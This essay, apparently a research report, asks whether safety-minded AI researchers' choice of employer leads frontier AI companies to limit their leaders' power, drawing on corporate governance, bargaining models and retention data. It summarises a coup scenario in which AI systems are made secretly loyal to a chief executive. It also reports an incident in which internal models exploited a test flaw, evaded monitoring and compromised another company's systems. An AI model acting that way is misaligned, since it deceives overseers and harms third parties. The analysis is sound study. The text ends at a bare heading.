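# Whether safety-minded researchers' choice of employer makes AI companies limit their leaders' power

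## What counts as a limit on an AI company's leaders

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for a small pool of skilled staff, some of whom worry about what the technology could do. A safety-minded researcher is a technical or policy employee who considers the risks of AI when choosing where to work, whether or not the job is on a safety team. Such people can refuse an offer, resign, found a rival, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called the two basic responses to a failing organisation "exit" (leaving it) and "voice" (trying to change it from within).

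Safety-minded researchers' choice of employer may have led some AI companies to limit their leaders' power, but regulators, investors, safety incidents or the leaders' own views might better explain any such limits. Comparing these explanations requires agreement on what counts as a limit. A definition that included every useful safety measure would be too broad, because such a measure can still leave nobody able to overrule the chief executive.

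Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues for worrying about leaders in particular. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of many people, who can refuse. AI that outperforms the best human experts would remove the need for them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, until an army adopts one of them. Leaders could also gain the means to seize power by reserving the strongest models for themselves, on grounds of security or productivity.

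The argument assumes AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledged. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, treats the early steps of a coup as more plausible since Anthropic's Mythos model. However, it also predicts that plotters would pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls the best AI. Even if a coup is implausible, a chief executive who can release a model over every objection, or sell it to an army, is a concern, though the stakes are much lower.

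Outsiders are badly placed to intervene, partly because they see so little. Outside testing has mostly covered particular capabilities and safeguards, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), and largely excludes companies' internal use of models before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an incident involving such use in July 2026, when internal OpenAI models exploited a flaw in their test environment, evaded monitoring and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper is about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access to a company's models and staff as an employee. Such an evaluator might well notice a leader misusing a model, but would need further power to stop it.

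### Who can check a chief executive

Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, listed nine kinds of actor that can influence how a company governs its AI. Managers, workers and investors act from inside the company, while business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments act from outside. The survey predates ChatGPT and deals mostly with Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, but it is still useful. Influence is much broader than the power to stop someone, though, since it includes a newspaper's ability to embarrass a chief executive it cannot dismiss.

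A board of directors can limit a company's leaders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which covers companies incorporated in Delaware, a corporation's board manages its business or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A company can therefore use its certificate, which is its founding document, to restrain its leaders or to protect them. The board appoints the chief executive. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgment rule, under which the law defers to directors who meet those duties.

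Shareholders usually elect the board, so whoever holds most of the votes ultimately decides who runs the company. If each share carries one vote, that is in principle the investors. In practice, fights over board seats are expensive and rare. Cihon and colleagues cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which won a total of 76 seats.

Many technology companies have dual-class shares instead, which let the public buy stock while a small group, usually the founders, keeps most of the votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the board that nominally oversees him, according to IMD's *Does SpaceX herald a new era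 of corporate dictatorship*. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52% of the votes with a far smaller part of the stock, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet investors once asked for a board committee to oversee risks to society. The request failed, partly because the founders did not support it, according to Cihon and colleagues.

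A board normally keeps at least a nominal power to dismiss the chief executive, even at a company with dual-class shares, as heise online's *SpaceX after IPO* notes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has removed that power from its board. Only holders of its Class B shares can vote Elon Musk out as chief executive, chair or director, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk controls those votes. SpaceX also chose to be a "controlled company", a category for firms in which one holder has more than half the voting power. Three officials who oversee public pension funds, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), had objected in their *Letter to SpaceX* that this status exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors. They also said that Musk could not be fired without his own consent.

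Anthropic is harder to classify. Its seven co-founders own an entity whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg's report on the filing for the company's 2026 stock-market listing. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders can therefore outvote all the ordinary shareholders if they act together, but no founder can do so alone. They also do not choose most of the directors, because another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board.

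Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but this legal form mostly doesn't limit its leaders. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why this duty is so weak. Courts defer to directors on how to strike the balance. The affected people cannot sue, and shareholders can sue over the company's purpose only if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth. The duty therefore allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do so.

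A nonprofit with voting control can limit a company's leaders because it can replace directors. Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* reports that the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation while owning 26% of it, and cites Hershey and Novo Nordisk as older companies controlled by mission-driven bodies. How well this check works depends on who sits on the nonprofit's board. If the same people run both organisations, or if the chief executive has a large say in choosing the nonprofit's directors, the nonprofit may not use its formal power. Outsiders can do little about that, since generally only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general may sue to enforce its directors' duties.

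Regulators can also remove a leader, at least from one post. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Musk with fraud in 2018 over a tweet about taking Tesla private, he had to step down as Tesla's chair for at least three years. That case had nothing to do with AI, and proposals for AI oversight do not always address a company's top leaders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies send regulators confidential evidence on insider threats, which it defines as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or tamper with internal models. This definition does not clearly cover a chief executive who misuses a model they have full authority to use.

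Staff have no formal power, but they can influence management because they are scarce. Cihon and colleagues reasoned that managers give way more readily to people who are hard to hire and replace, and warned that this influence could fade as universities trained more of them. In Forethought's scenario, it could also fade because a company that can run on AI systems need not fear a walkout. A venture capitalist wrote in early 2025, in Brookings' *Researchers United*, that AI researchers might be the most powerful workforce in modern history. He conceded, though, that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

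Employees can also use their power to oppose limits on leaders. Those who own equity gain when the company grows, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* groups them with big suppliers as "superstakeholders" who push AI companies towards profit. Its main evidence is from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive and employees helped to get him reinstated by threatening to leave. The board's power to fire him was an existing limit on leadership, and hard-to-replace employees helped to defeat it.

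### Three grades of change

The changes companies make under pressure differ mostly in how easily leaders can undo them. A limit on leadership is a rule or body that can stop or remove a chief executive or founder, and that they cannot abolish on their own. A process commitment is a procedure that leaders promise to follow, such as a safety review or an outside evaluation, but can still change or drop. A policy concession is a change to a single decision, such as a contract term, a donation or a position on a bill, that creates no lasting rule.

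Suppose an AI company's board has a committee of outside directors that can block the release of a model, and the chief executive can neither overrule the committee nor replace its members. The committee limits the leaders' power, but only over releases. The company also publishes a procedure under which a safety team reviews each model before launch. This is a process commitment rather than a limit, even if the procedure is strict and everyone follows it, because management wrote it and can rewrite it. Then, after a petition from staff, the company cancels a contract with a police force. This is a policy concession, because nothing prevents the company from signing a similar contract next year.

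Small details can move a case from one grade to another. If the invented company's chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, he can act alone to replace the directors on the committee and then cancel it. The published review would move to a stronger grade if a law punished the company for departing from it. Forethought makes a similar distinction among its own proposals, saying that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards inside a company, but nobody inside can unilaterally remove government oversight.

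An advisory body may not limit a company's leaders, even when they follow its advice. Cihon and colleagues describe an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, which advised against selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and management took the advice. They also describe an outside council on AI that Google disbanded soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its membership. Neither body was a limit on leadership, because management was free to ignore the Axon board's advice and to close the Google council.

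The grades measure whether a change shifted power, not how much good it does. A cancelled contract may prevent more harm than a committee that never blocks anything. Judged by shifts in power, the worker campaigns in the 2021 survey achieved little even where they succeeded. Google's managers dropped projects, published principles and changed some workplace policies, but none of the campaigns gave anybody the power to overrule a chief executive.

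### When researchers deserve the credit

Four questions help in deciding whether researchers caused a change:

1. Did they ask for this, or for something close to it, before it happened?
2. Does the timing fit?
3. Did the company, or people inside it, name staff pressure as a reason?
4. Would regulators, investors, a safety incident or bad publicity have produced the change anyway?

Whether something else caused the change is usually the deciding question, and the one with the worst evidence. In 2018, for example, hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and management kept selling it. Shareholder resolutions on the subject failed in 2019 and 2020. Then in 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would no longer sell facial recognition to police, and Amazon and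 Microsoft soon did the same. This was two years after the employees' letter, and the influence that Microsoft's president acknowledged in an interview was the example of IBM and Amazon. Cihon and colleagues thought it possible that each company would have acted without the others, given the public mood. The employees may have helped to raise the demand, but the protests explain the timing much better.

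A count of visible protests will miss some of the influence that researchers have, and perhaps the most effective part of it. A company that expects resignations can limit its leaders' power before anyone resigns or circulates a letter, and the leaders then appear to have acted from conviction. Colleagues at AI companies told Cihon, Schuett and Baum that low-risk objections, such as raising an ethical concern in a project meeting, were common, but hardly anyone documents them, while open letters and walkouts get plenty of coverage. Some former employees have also signed non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company.

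When leaders do what staff asked, staff pressure can look more effective than it was. Leaders who already wanted to drop an awkward contract, or who expected a regulator to demand a review procedure within the year, lose nothing by thanking their staff for the idea, and doing so may help them recruit. Organisers are unlikely to refuse the credit. Public thanks are therefore rather weak evidence of staff influence. Documents from before the decision, such as board minutes or internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit, are much stronger evidence.

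Comparing companies helps somewhat, because American firms face much the same regulators and their leaders read the same news. If only the companies whose researchers had pressed for a limit adopted one, staff pressure would seem a better explanation, though there are too few frontier companies for the comparison to settle much. It also helps to ask what the people who made a change gave up. A chief executive may lose very little by giving up a contract. Giving someone else the power to dismiss him is a real sacrifice, and staff pressure is only one possible explanation for it. Founders sometimes bind themselves before they have hired many people, out of conviction or because they expect the people they want to hire to care. In the second case, researchers would have shaped the company without demanding anything, and the test's opening question would not detect their influence.

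## How scarce researchers could bargain for limits on leaders

Founders who limit their own power in order to attract future recruits are responding to a labour market in which few people can build a frontier model. Some of those people care who controls the company. They would accept lower pay to work under a chief executive who is accountable to someone, or would leave one who isn't. Leaders who keep all their power therefore have to offer higher salaries, have more offers refused, and risk a large group leaving at a bad moment. Leaders who accept a limit also give something up, mainly the freedom to decide alone. They should accept it if they would lose less by doing so than by keeping all their power.

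This bargaining could fail at several points. For example, the company may find replacements, or its leaders may offer a concession that matters less to them than their own power.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about customers and citizens as much as employees. When a customer exits by buying something else, the seller learns that something is wrong but not what. Voice, or complaining, also conveys the reason, but it takes more effort and managers can ignore it.

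Hirschman worried that easy exit would weaken voice. In his example, the teaching at a publicly funded school gets worse. The parents who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are the first to move their children to private schools. The school changes little, because it has no financial reason to improve and its sharpest critics have gone.

An AI company could drift in the same way. If the researchers most worried about the chief executive's power resign, fewer people will be left to raise the subject. The comparison with the school holds best where researchers are easy to replace, because companies do suffer when they lose people they cannot easily replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) notes a common perception that AI researchers are too skilled, mobile and free at work to have much reason to resist their employers.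 Researchers who can quickly find another job may not bother to spend years campaigning for a better board.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal researcher stays for a while and argues, hoping to put things right. But managers often treat critics as disloyal, so loyal employees may keep quiet. Others neither leave nor complain but stop making an effort. An employee without any loyalty may also stay just because their shares have not yet vested (become theirs to keep).

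Voice works best when backed by a believable threat of exit. Political scientists have turned Hirschman's theory into a formal game between a citizen and a government, in which the government restrains itself if the citizen can credibly leave and the government depends on the citizen. AI researchers would likewise need somewhere else to go and an employer that cannot manage without them. Exit can also prompt voice. Hirschman later wrote that the mass departure from East Germany in 1989 brought many who wanted to stay onto the streets to demand change. A researcher's resignation might similarly prompt colleagues to speak up, even if the company fills the vacancy within a month.

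### What workers will give up for an employer they approve of

In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay workers demand for a job feature they dislike, or the pay they give up for one they value. Night shifts, for instance, usually pay more than day shifts. If researchers like working where somebody can overrule the chief executive, a company with such a limit could hire them for less than rivals without one could.

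Studies of ordinary jobs suggest that people value an employer's social conduct. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real company, advertised jobs, and varied the wage and whether they presented the work as socially oriented. The social message raised applications by 25%, roughly as much as a 36% wage rise would have. It also attracted more productive workers. The experiment measured interest in a job rather than pay that anyone gave up.

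In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) used Swedish employment records to compare pay across sectors. Workers in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned roughly a tenth less than comparable workers elsewhere, and the gap was wider among the highly skilled. Workers were not randomly assigned to jobs, so other differences between the sectors could account for some of the gap.

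Neither study concerns who holds power in a company. A jobseeker can picture the people a charity helps, or a cleaner factory, much more easily than they can judge whether a trust or a board committee would stand up to a founder. Researchers might therefore give up very little for a limit they don't trust, or a lot for one that later proves ineffective.

Researchers' preference for limits on leaders may not necessarily put pressure on every company. If enough good researchers are indifferent to governance, a company with an all-powerful founder can hire them at the normal rate, while those who worry about governance join a rival they prefer. Both companies get the staff they need, and the founder keeps his power without paying extra. He has to pay more to keep it only when the indifferent candidates run out.

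### When a limit is worth granting

A simple condition captures the bargain. It is illustrative, and it leaves out a good deal. A limit is worth granting when

n·d·w + q·L > K

Here n is the number of researchers who care about the limit, d is the share of their pay they would give up for it, and w is their annual pay. The limit lowers the yearly chance of a damaging mass exit by q, and L is the loss from one such exit. K is the yearly value leaders place on the discretion they lose.

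Suppose 200 researchers, each earning $1 million a year, would take a 10% pay cut to work at a company that limits its leaders' power. The limit would save the company $20 million a year. Suppose it also lowers the yearly chance of a mass exit by two percentage points, and such an exit would cost $5 billion. That reduction in risk is worth an average of $100 million a year. The limit is then worth $120 million a year to the company, so the leaders should grant it if they value their lost discretion at less than that.

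Most of the benefit comes from the risk of a joint exit. The 200 researchers would have to give up half their salaries to match it through pay alone. A fall of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a mass exit would be worth as much as their entire pay cut. A company cannot save more on these researchers than it pays them, but a walkout could delay its next model, send customers to a rival and frighten investors, which may cost it far more than the researchers who left ever earned.

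Leaders may refuse a limit even when the company would gain on balance. The company gets the $120 million, but the leaders personally lose control, and a chief executive who owns little stock may prefer to keep it. For founders who want a limit out of conviction, K is very low or even negative. K should also be lower for a committee that can only delay a release than for a trust that can dismiss the chief executive.

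The condition also leaves out cheaper alternatives that leaders could offer. Suppose a limit would bring in $120 million and cost the leaders $60 million in lost discretion, for a net gain of $60 million. Suppose also that a process commitment, such as a published safety review, would reassure staff three-quarters as well, bringing in $90 million, and would cost the leaders only $10 million. The commitment would leave them $80 million ahead, so they would choose it even though the limit meets the condition.

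A company can also use money to keep researchers without limiting its leaders' power. The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Researchers who want a limit therefore have to keep insisting on it when the company offers a promise or a raise instead.

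### Why one resignation changes so little

A single resignation barely changes q. In the example, the company fears losing so many people at once that it cannot finish its next model. It can cover for one person, and one departure usually doesn't make the other 199 more likely to leave. Exceptions include a manager whose whole team would follow, or the only person who understands a vital system.

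Researchers who want a limit on leaders' power face a free-rider problem, which Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the company adopts a limit, everyone who wants it benefits, including those who risked nothing, so each has a reason to leave the risk to somebody else. For example, a researcher might stand to lose $1 million in unvested shares by resigning, and think that her resignation would raise the chance of a limit by one in a thousand. Resigning to get the limit then makes sense only if the limit is worth at least $1 billion to her. She may still resign because she cannot bear to take part, rather than to bargain for a limit.

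Threatening to leave is more worthwhile if researchers act together. If a hundred of them make the threat, and this raises the chance of a limit by 20 percentage points, the limit need only be worth $5 million to each of them to justify the risk. That figure could be lower if they expect the leaders to give way before anyone has to leave. Each would still rather the other 99 took the risk. Organisers can reduce that temptation with a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed, so that nobody takes the risk alone.

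OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that a joint threat to quit can work, though theirs helped bring back the chief executive whom the board had fired. That demand was also easy to agree on. Researchers who want to limit leaders' power first have to choose which limit to demand, and they may disagree about how a board should be designed.

### The case that researchers hold the power

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet". He said they were scarce, so each had a lot of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that remark, then examines where the power came from and whether it would last.

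Belfield reviewed activism between 2013 and 2019 and assessed the researchers' bargaining position using five factors from labour economics, most of which favoured the researchers. AI companies' products need constant maintenance, so management cannot easily wait out a dispute, and companies that serve the public have to worry about bad press. A handful of remaining staff cannot do the work, and demand for skilled people exceeded supply. Researchers also seemed willing to act. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. However, the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements were widespread.

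These are mostly reasons to expect a high L in the condition above. The survey is a weak guide to q because it counted people who left over products, and a researcher who would quit over a weapons contract may not care who appoints the board.

Belfield also describes staff as a "veto player", a party whose agreement a change requires. Management and the US government had perhaps seen military AI as a matter between the two of them until researchers objected. A veto helps staff stop something new, such as a contract, but a limit on leaders is also new, and leaders can often veto it. Staff vetoes should therefore win policy concessions, such as Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon, more readily than limits on leaders.

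Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings essay, goes further and argues that researchers may hold more power than chief executives. An accomplished technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Bahat accepts that the number has grown, but the work may require a doctorate, which takes years, so companies cannot quickly find more people. The figure of 100 is far below the estimates of AI talent that Belfield collected, which ran from about 22,400 to 300,000, because it covers only the people able to build the most advanced models. Losing these people would hurt companies the most.

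Bahat has a stake in the subject because venture investors profit by backing people who leave to found companies, and he has invested in AI for more than a decade. He reports that executives at AI companies agree with him in private, but executives trying to keep their staff have good reason to say they agree.

His proposals would do more to give employees a voice than to limit leaders. He imagines employees pressing for an elected representative on the company's board, or for something like a works council, a formal body through which staff advise executives. Researchers would learn more and be heard sooner. But neither arrangement would limit leaders unless it came with a veto or a majority.

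### Who replaces the people who leave

Bahat thinks that the people who replace departing researchers often have similar ideas, in which case the company has gained little by letting the first group go. However, he also says that some AI companies are tempted to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical.

Researchers can lose bargaining power by resigning a few at a time. If 50 of the 200 researchers in the example leave and less worried people replace them, the pay that the company could save by adopting a limit falls from $20 million to $15 million. The threat of a joint exit probably weakens even more, because the 50 who left were likely the most willing to go, and the 150 who remain may be too few or too settled to worry the company's leaders.

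Losing a researcher hurts a company even if it can hire a replacement. A researcher who joins or founds a rival does more damage than one who retires, because the move also strengthens a competitor. Bahat points out that some people who left OpenAI to start new companies said they wanted to build AI with different values on safety.

Belfield left open whether newcomers would share the older culture. AI researchers had once been few enough to attend the same small conferences, and a larger community might be less cohesive. But university courses on AI ethics could make recruits more engaged, and more people might join in once activism seemed normal. Reis, who builds on Belfield's work, thought resistance had lessened by 2025, and cited some evidence that big AI companies were doing more military work with less objection from staff. Staff turnover could explain that, but so could a change in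 politics or in what the same people think of military work.

### What happens when AI does the research

AI could eventually replace researchers more completely than any new hire could. Lovely argued in 2026 that researchers' power was near its peak, because they were very hard to replace but were building the technology that would replace them. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, companies can buy chips instead of employing their most expensive people, and researchers can no longer gain leverage by threatening to leave. Lovely urged researchers to use their leverage while they had it, though he expected full automation to come later than 2026. He thought that even in 2026 they had considerable influence over military contracts but probably could not divert their employers from the central aim of building AI that can do all of AI research.

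In the worked example, suppose that AI takes over enough of the research to halve the loss from a mass exit, to $2.5 billion. The benefit of avoiding that risk falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the total benefit falls from $120 million to $70 million. Leaders who value their discretion at $100 million a year would have accepted the limit before but will now refuse it, even though the researchers care just as much and are just as ready to leave.

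Google DeepMind's latest figures suggest that AI has automated much of the work of writing code but much less of research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that by September AI was doing most of the work on 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes. Yet only 11.9% of requests to merge code into the shared codebase needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts by hand.

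DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious in November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used for the next Gemini models. Neither account is neutral, since a company has reasons to downplay acceleration in a safety report and emphasize it in an interview. But the two are compatible, because AI that helps scientists design, train and debug models can contribute a great deal while the company still needs the scientists.

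A company may not need these researchers for long, or may need fewer of them. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by the time The Decoder published *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, with human developers reviewing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and reports that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming.

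Researchers' bargaining power depends on how many people the company cannot do without, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of it. The number of people the company needs could fall even if a human steers every change, because one person with good AI may be able to steer as much code as ten people used to write.

Researchers' leverage could also rise before it falls. A researcher who directs many AI agents gets more done than she did alone, so the company loses more if she leaves. A small group is also easier to organise, and each member can see that her own exit matters. If only twenty people could steer the research, they might bargain better than 200 did, until AI could steer it without them. But leaders would help choose those twenty, and could pick people who don't object to how they run the company.

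凤凰网 points out that training a large model takes months, and that new chips and data centres take years, so faster coding cannot speed up everything. These physical bottlenecks are a good reason to expect slower progress in AI, but they offer researchers little protection and no extra leverage, because researchers cannot withhold chips or electricity.

A leader who expects automation has a reason to stall. Suppose he values his discretion at $100 million a year, and the loss from a mass exit will halve after one year. Granting a permanent limit would leave him $20 million better off in the first year and $30 million worse off in each later year, so he should refuse if he plans to stay for two years or more. Staff may leave while he stalls, but a process commitment might keep them until he needs them less, and he could then drop it. Lovely argues that AI companies have abandoned most of their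 voluntary promises once these conflicted with their material interests.

Leaders may come to value discretion more over the same period. If Forethought is right that advanced AI could free a leader from needing other people's cooperation, control of an AI company will become more valuable while researchers are losing the means to contest it.

Researchers therefore have good reason to ask early, and for a limit rather than a promise, because leaders who later need their staff less cannot cancel a limit alone. In a loose historical parallel, some American states and territories expanded married women's property rights in the mid-nineteenth century to attract women, who were in demand there as workers, and the rights outlasted the shortage. A limit in a company's charter is less secure than a legal right, since leaders can remove it if they persuade enough directors and shareholders.

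## What recruiting and retention data show about researchers' preferences

Researchers' past moves offer some evidence of how much they want limits on their leaders' power. If these limits mattered much to them, they should tend to leave companies where nobody can overrule the chief executive, and should turn down at least some money to stay at companies where somebody can. But companies also differ in pay, colleagues, computing power, mission and reputation for safety, and a LinkedIn profile shows that someone moved but not why.

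### Who stays and who leaves

The most quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

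SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. Meta's AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn, so the 64% covers the whole of Meta and reveals little about its AI researchers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was new and small. A few months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer AI companies out of its longer-term retention figures for lack of data. SignalFire also invests in AI start-ups and uses the same database to help them hire, so its reports also serve as marketing.

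SignalFire's ratios may partly reflect company size, not just employees' preferences. A large company can lose more people to a small one than it gains from it, even if staff at both are equally willing to switch. Suppose 3,000 engineers work at one company and 300 at another, and 2% of each group moves to the other in a year. Sixty people go one way and six the other, a ratio of 10 to 1. SignalFire itself expected some imbalance, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

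The retention rates do not suggest that researchers prefer constrained leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive for a few days in 2023, yet OpenAI retained a smaller share of its staff than DeepMind, whose parent company's founders hold most of the votes. This compares only two companies, and the crisis itself may have driven people out of OpenAI. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's lead in retention to autonomy, flexible working, career paths that do not force people into management, and a product that developers like.

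SignalFire (2026) did not update these comparisons, so the best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that also used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

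A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if people leave it at the usual rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for this. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If each company had started 2025 with 100 researchers and grown at its own rate, Anthropic would have gained a net 152 people, which at 22 hires per departure means that about 7 left. OpenAI would have lost about 21. Anthropic therefore probably does keep people better, though many of its staff had joined too recently to have had much time to become unhappy.

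Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Meta attracted almost as many as Anthropic, even though Mark Zuckerberg can choose Meta's board, a power no single founder has at Anthropic.

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were due to cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet gone public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and suddenly had to build products for Google. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Nobody in Nolan's account complained that Google's founders had too much power.

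### What Meta's offers tested

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers to work for Mark Zuckerberg, a founder whom nobody could remove. Its pay packages ran to $300 million over four years and could include compensation for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving another company, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta made at least ten offers on that scale to OpenAI staff, according to WIRED reporting quoted by M.G. Siegler. Zuckerberg also said that having the most computing power per researcher helped in "attracting the best people", in an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

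By August 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). Many of those contacted may never have received an offer, so these figures don't give an acceptance rate. The recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg chose to lead the new team. Meta also hired at least two people from Anthropic, both former Meta employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, as well.

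According to Jin and Hagey's sources, OpenAI researchers who turned down Meta thought OpenAI was closest to building artificial general intelligence, wanted to work at a smaller company, and were wary of their work going into a product driven by advertising. The worry about advertising comes closest to an ethical objection, but it concerns what Meta sells. A researcher could hold it just as strongly if Meta's shareholders could dismiss Zuckerberg.

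The claim that Anthropic's employees stayed because of its mission comes mainly from the company's leaders. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Amodei said many employees had turned Meta down and that he would not raise individual salaries to match its offers. He said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which nobody could buy. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, a co-founder, said that the best he could hope for at Meta was money, whereas at Anthropic he could affect the future of humanity. He did not blame people who accepted Meta's offers, since their circumstances might be different.

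Refusing Meta may not have cost Anthropic's staff much. Jin and Hagey gave the company's value as $170 billion in August 2025. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading in November 2026. The company's value had risen about tenfold, although the rise per share was smaller because it had issued new stock. An employee with $20 million of shares who stayed could have ended up richer than one who left for $100 million. Nobody could be sure of this in 2025, but staff knew how fast the company was growing. A refusal therefore does not prove that someone gave up money for a principle.

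Some researchers who turn down a company later join it. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion, a description Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He refused, as did his colleagues. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* reports that one reason was doubt about Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg had picked to help run the new lab. By October, Tulloch had joined Meta. By April 2026, five of the founding team were at Meta, three were back at OpenAI and one was at xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

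Tulloch's earlier career also suggests that pay is one of the things that matter to him. In 2016, when he earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, OpenAI was offering recruits $300,000 including bonus. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Tulloch joined seven years later, when ChatGPT was famous and OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply.

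### Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic

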